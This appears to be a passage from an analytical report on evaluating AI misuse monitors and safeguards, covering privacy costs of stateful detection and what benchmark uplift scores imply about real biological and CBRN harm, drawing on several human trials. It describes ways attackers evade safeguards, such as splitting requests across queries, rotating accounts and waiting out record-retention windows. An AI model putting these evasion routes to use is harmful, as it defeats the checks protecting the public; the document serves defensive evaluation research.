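A stateful defence requires the company to keep and analyse its customers' requests, and nearly all of those customers have done nothing wrong. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and treats false alarms as an ethical question. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 10,089 of a million accounts. If reviewers read 30 requests from each flagged account, they would read about 300,000 requests, 99% of them from ordinary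 customers.

BSD's buffer holds only 30 requests per user, and the company could delete the rest after scoring them, which is an advantage over storing complete histories. However, the buffer holds the requests that look worst out of context, and for a nurse, a novelist or a security researcher these could also be the most sensitive ones. An automated system also still has to read every request to choose which ones to keep.

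A company can also delete old records. FragBench's design lets links between events expire after a set time, which limits storage and surveillance. But an attacker who waits longer than that would start again with a clean history. The right retention period depends on how many more attacks the company would miss by shortening it. An evaluator can measure this by running the same attacks with histories of, for example, 7, 30 and 90 days.

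A third option is to analyse records of activity instead of text. Much of the data FragBench's detectors use is of this kind, including the order of tool calls and the size of the results. These records reveal less about a customer than their messages do, though file names and web addresses can still be private. They are much less useful for a chatbot that answers questions without tools, as in BSD's biology tests.

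Measures against account rotation can make the privacy problem worse. Strict identity checks would attach a legal name to each history, and linking accounts by content would combine records, such as work and medical questions, that customers may have kept separate for good reasons. A company could limit this by using both measures only for its most capable models or for accounts that an initial detector has flagged. The evaluator should test that narrower system, because a detector that can link accounts only after one is flagged will catch some attackers later than one that links them from the start.

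## What benchmark uplift says about real-world harm

BSD's uplift of 26 points means that an attacker who split up questions for GPT-5 got about 13 more of the fifty right than they would have by guessing. Concluding that this attacker could also do more harm requires four assumptions: the questions represent the harmful task, the attacker can act on the answers, the weak model is a fair stand-in for a person, and knowledge is what the attacker lacks. Several recent trials with human participants provide evidence on these assumptions.

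### From fifty questions to a whole task

A BSD question tests one piece of knowledge and offers four options. A real project has many steps, and nobody supplies the options.

Gains on single questions don't raise the chance of completing a whole project proportionally, and a small gain can matter far more than a large one. Suppose a project has ten independent steps that all have to work. If the attacker's chance of getting each step right rises from 25% to 50%, the chance of completing the project rises about a thousandfold, but only to one in a thousand. If the chance per step rises by just 9 points, from 90% to 99%, the chance of completing the project rises from 35% to 90%.

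Real attackers can retry a failed step or take another route, so this example understates their chances. But they also have to find out which answers are wrong, and the BSD score implies that only a third are right. Acting on a wrong answer can waste weeks of laboratory work, even though the same answer carries no penalty on a test.

The best defence of the first premise is that models that do well on BSD also tend to do well on LAB-Bench's practical research tasks. Someone who could answer none of these questions would probably get stuck at some point. But LAB-Bench is also a written test, and the correlation is across models, not people.

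### Acting on the answers

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that lack of skill often holds untrained people back in biology more than lack of knowledge does. In this pilot study, ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 and the internet succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. With groups this small, a gap at least that large in ChatGPT's favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time even if ChatGPT made no difference. Experts also helped participants who got stuck.

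During preparations for the pilot, an earlier version of ChatGPT that could handle video and audio often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one, which illustrates the problem with written advice.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger randomised trial. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They worked alone, in four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

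The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed them, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids using "uplift" to label such trials, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

But the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

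The results for individual tasks look better for the models. On cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher among people with models on 21 of them. A post-hoc analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and a doubling.

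Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more did not do better at cell culture.

However, these were novices, and a trained biologist could act on advice that a novice can't use. The models are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. In computer security, it is often easier to turn an answer into an action, since a model can run code itself, as Claude did for GTG-1002. The second premise is therefore stronger for cyberattacks than for biology, even though Brown and colleagues measured less uplift on their cybersecurity questions.

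### A weak model in place of a person

Brown and colleagues write that models without safeguards may be "cheap (but imperfect) substitutes" for non-experts. In a cybersecurity test, for example, a weak model might represent a beginner or intermediate programmer. They use this claim to argue that BSD is useful, but they do not test it with people.

A weak model can stand in for a person only if it gains about as much from the strong model as the person would. Whether it does depends on the starting knowledge of each and on how well each uses the help.

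In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured how much language models improve novices' performance. They gave 57 novices computer-based biology tasks from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for some tasks. Ten participants had no science background and alternated between using only the internet and using the internet with several leading models. The other 47 had science and programming backgrounds, and each typically did one task under one condition.

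After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, which is about three and a half times as high, or 12 percentage points higher. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers fixing problems in laboratory work, the novices' average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. Experts without AI scored 22.2%, though they had at most 30 minutes per question. Models made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper for that task, so there was less to find with a model.

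The models often did better alone than with a novice. On LAB-Bench, novices with models scored 42.2%, while the models alone scored 60.5%. On a molecular biology test, the scores were 25.3% and 49.2%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found some of its questions online.

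An Oxford trial of medical chatbots found an even larger loss. It had nearly 1,300 participants (*Study: AI chatbots may give unsafe medical advice*, Becker's Hospital Review). Given the scenarios directly, the chatbots identified relevant conditions in the vast majority of cases, one of the researchers wrote in *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* (Business Standard). But people who used the chatbots did no better than people who relied on their usual sources. Some chatbot users left out important details, and others overlooked the right diagnosis in the chatbot's reply.

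These results suggest that BSD could overstate what a novice would gain, because a novice is more likely than its weak model to omit details from a question or lose interest halfway through an answer. But a determined person can also do things that Qwen2.5-7B, as BSD uses it, can't, such as examine a failed experiment, study a subject for six months or ask a friend for help. Whether BSD overstates or understates the gain therefore probably depends on the task.

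An evaluator could test whether a weak model can stand in for human novices by giving it the same tasks and strong models that Zhang and colleagues gave their participants. If the weak model gained most on the benchmarks where people gained most, it would be useful for deciding which risks to study first, even if the sizes of the gains differed. Until someone runs this test, a weak model is reasonable for cheap screening, but its uplift is not an estimate of human uplift.

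Human uplift could also grow without new models if people learned to use existing ones better. According to Hindustan Times, newer models working alone score 55% to 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about twice what the novices scored with help from older models.

### Whether knowledge is what the attacker lacks

An attacker may know what to do and still lack materials, money, practical skill or a way to avoid the police. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) covers more of these obstacles than BSD does. In the study, researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights asked 527 non-experts to plan simulated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The plans had to fit a fixed budget and cover stages such as acquiring resources and avoiding detection.

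One group planned with a search engine, and another with an unreleased model. A third planned without the model and then used it to revise the plan. Technical and operational experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if at least one measure improved for both new and revised plans. Each improvement had to be statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the measure's range.

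Only the radiological plans met this standard. In the chemical domain, experts rated 69% of the model's instruction as expert-level or better, yet the model provided no material uplift. The technical and operational experts also estimated the chance that a model-assisted chemical plan would lead to a delivered weapon, and the lowest of their average estimates was about 11%. Perhaps the participants could find equally good instruction online, failed to use what the model gave them, or faced obstacles that instruction could not remove. Any of these would prevent better answers from leading to more harm.

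The 11% is an expert judgement, since nobody carried out the plans. The premise also holds better for some attackers than for others. An organised group with money, equipment and trained staff but without one speciality could gain a lot from a few correct answers. But it could also hire a specialist instead, so the uplift for novices, whether low or high, doesn't settle how much such a group would gain.

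### People who split up their requests

These trials mostly measure how much a model can help, and provide little evidence about what its safeguards prevent. Hong and colleagues used models with their safety classifiers switched off, which was sensible for measuring capability because a refusal would have hidden whether the model could help.

Zhang and colleagues used models with safeguards, and 89.6% of participants gave no indication of difficulty in getting past them. The paper treats this as evidence that safeguards barely hinder misuse, but participants may not have mentioned refusals, and the tasks may have included few requests that the models would refuse. The study also had no comparison group using models without safeguards.

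Gupta and colleagues came closest to testing safeguards. After finding uplift in the radiological domain, Amazon changed the model's training and content moderation, and follow-up testing found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is encouraging, but participants who accept a refusal and move on reveal little about whether a safeguard would stop someone who keeps trying. If the follow-up had fewer participants, it could also have missed uplift that was still there, because the threshold requires statistical significance.

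None of the four trials reports a group assigned to split up requests to get around safeguards. The control groups also had no AI, whereas the attacker in BSD already has a weak model. The trials' results therefore can't be substituted for r_attack − r_weak.

A trial of covert misuse would need three groups of people, all with access to the internet and a good open-weight model. The first group would have nothing else, the second would also have the guarded model, and the third would also have the same model without safeguards. People in the second group would be trained to split up requests and rewarded for succeeding. The evaluator could then calculate how much uplift the safeguards leave people with and what share they block.

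Such a trial is difficult to design because guarded models will usually help with tasks that are safe for novices to carry out. Researchers could get around this by training a model to refuse help with a safe laboratory procedure, then having participants try to get that help from it. Nikolić and colleagues likewise made a model refuse something harmless when they measured the jailbreak tax. The result would depend on whether the artificial refusals resembled real ones.

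The trial would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 5% to 10%, it would need about 430 people per group, or nearly 1,300 across three groups. Measuring progress through separate steps would probably require fewer people.

### Multiple-choice questions, plans and laboratory work

The formats in these studies support different conclusions.

| Format | Example | What a higher score supports | What stays uncertain |
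|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | BSD | The attacker has more correct information | Whether they would know what to ask, or could use the answer |
| Plans scored by experts | Gupta and colleagues | Experts judge the plan more accurate, complete or likely to work | Whether it would work |
| Tasks people carry out | Hong and colleagues | People can complete more of a real procedure | Whether the procedure resembles the harmful one closely enough |

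Plans can cover a whole project, but their style may influence the people who score them. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models wrote answers that were about 38 words longer, had more step-by-step lists and were slightly less clear. Even an expert who wasn't told who had used a model could recognise that style or mistake it for competence.

A scoring rule can also be too easy to satisfy. Gupta and colleagues counted a conversation as technical instruction if one of the model's replies contained a word from each of two lists. At least 96% of the model-assisted plans in every domain involved such a conversation, so the measure could hardly distinguish between domains and was much less informative than the expert ratings.

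Laboratory tasks avoid much of this subjectivity because instruments can measure the result, but the tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard. The Los Alamos researchers recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. Hong and colleagues' trial shows that a task can also be too hard to reveal a difference, because almost nobody completes it even with AI. The Los Alamos researchers also suggest dividing the procedure into segments that participants can attempt even if they failed the previous one. That would preserve more information, but it wouldn't show whether anyone could complete the whole procedure alone.

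Mahato usefully addresses these limits by listing the strongest claim that each kind of evidence can support. He does not claim that the biology safeguards he studied reduce biological risk, because he did not measure any real-world outcome. By the same standard, BSD's 26 points support a claim about access to correct answers on hazardous subjects, which is enough to compare safeguards cheaply before paying for a human trial.

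### Capability thresholds and the missing estimates

Developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. According to Gupta and colleagues, these thresholds depend largely on whether a model gives non-experts expert-level instruction and materially improves their ability to produce and use a weapon. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials with human novices contributed to its decision to apply stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, to Claude Opus 4.

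A residual uplift figure is more useful for deciding whether the safeguards are good enough for release. If a strong, adaptive attack gives almost no uplift over the best open-weight model, the developer has good reason to think the guarded model adds little on tasks like those tested. If the uplift is large, the developer could be required to improve the safeguards or run a human trial before release.

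BSD's 26 points can't be compared directly with an existing threshold such as Gupta and colleagues' minimum of 10% of a measure's range, because BSD's score is based on correct answers and their threshold applies to experts' opinions of a plan.

To estimate risk, a developer would also need to know how many people would try, how often they would overcome the other obstacles, and how much harm each success would cause. In the simplest model,

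extra harm per year = N × b × Δk × H,

where N is the number of people who try each year, b is the share who can overcome everything except the lack of knowledge, Δk is the increase in their chance of having the knowledge they need, and H is the average harm from a successful attack.

Suppose 100 people attempt an attack each year and, very generously, Δk equals BSD's uplift of 0.26. The model then adds one successful attack about every 38 years if one in 1,000 of them can overcome the other obstacles, or about every 3,800 years if only one in 100,000 can. The benchmark result is compatible with both rates, and attacks are too rare to provide much data for choosing between them.

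The factors also affect one another. People who can overcome the other obstacles may already be experts, who would learn less from the model. A model that helps with planning could raise b as well as Δk, and N could rise if attacks look easier. The average harm H can hide a small chance of an enormous disaster, so a developer should estimate the severe cases separately.

A company choosing between two safeguards needs much less information. If N, b and H are the same under both, the one with half the Δk also leaves half the extra harm, even if nobody knows the total.
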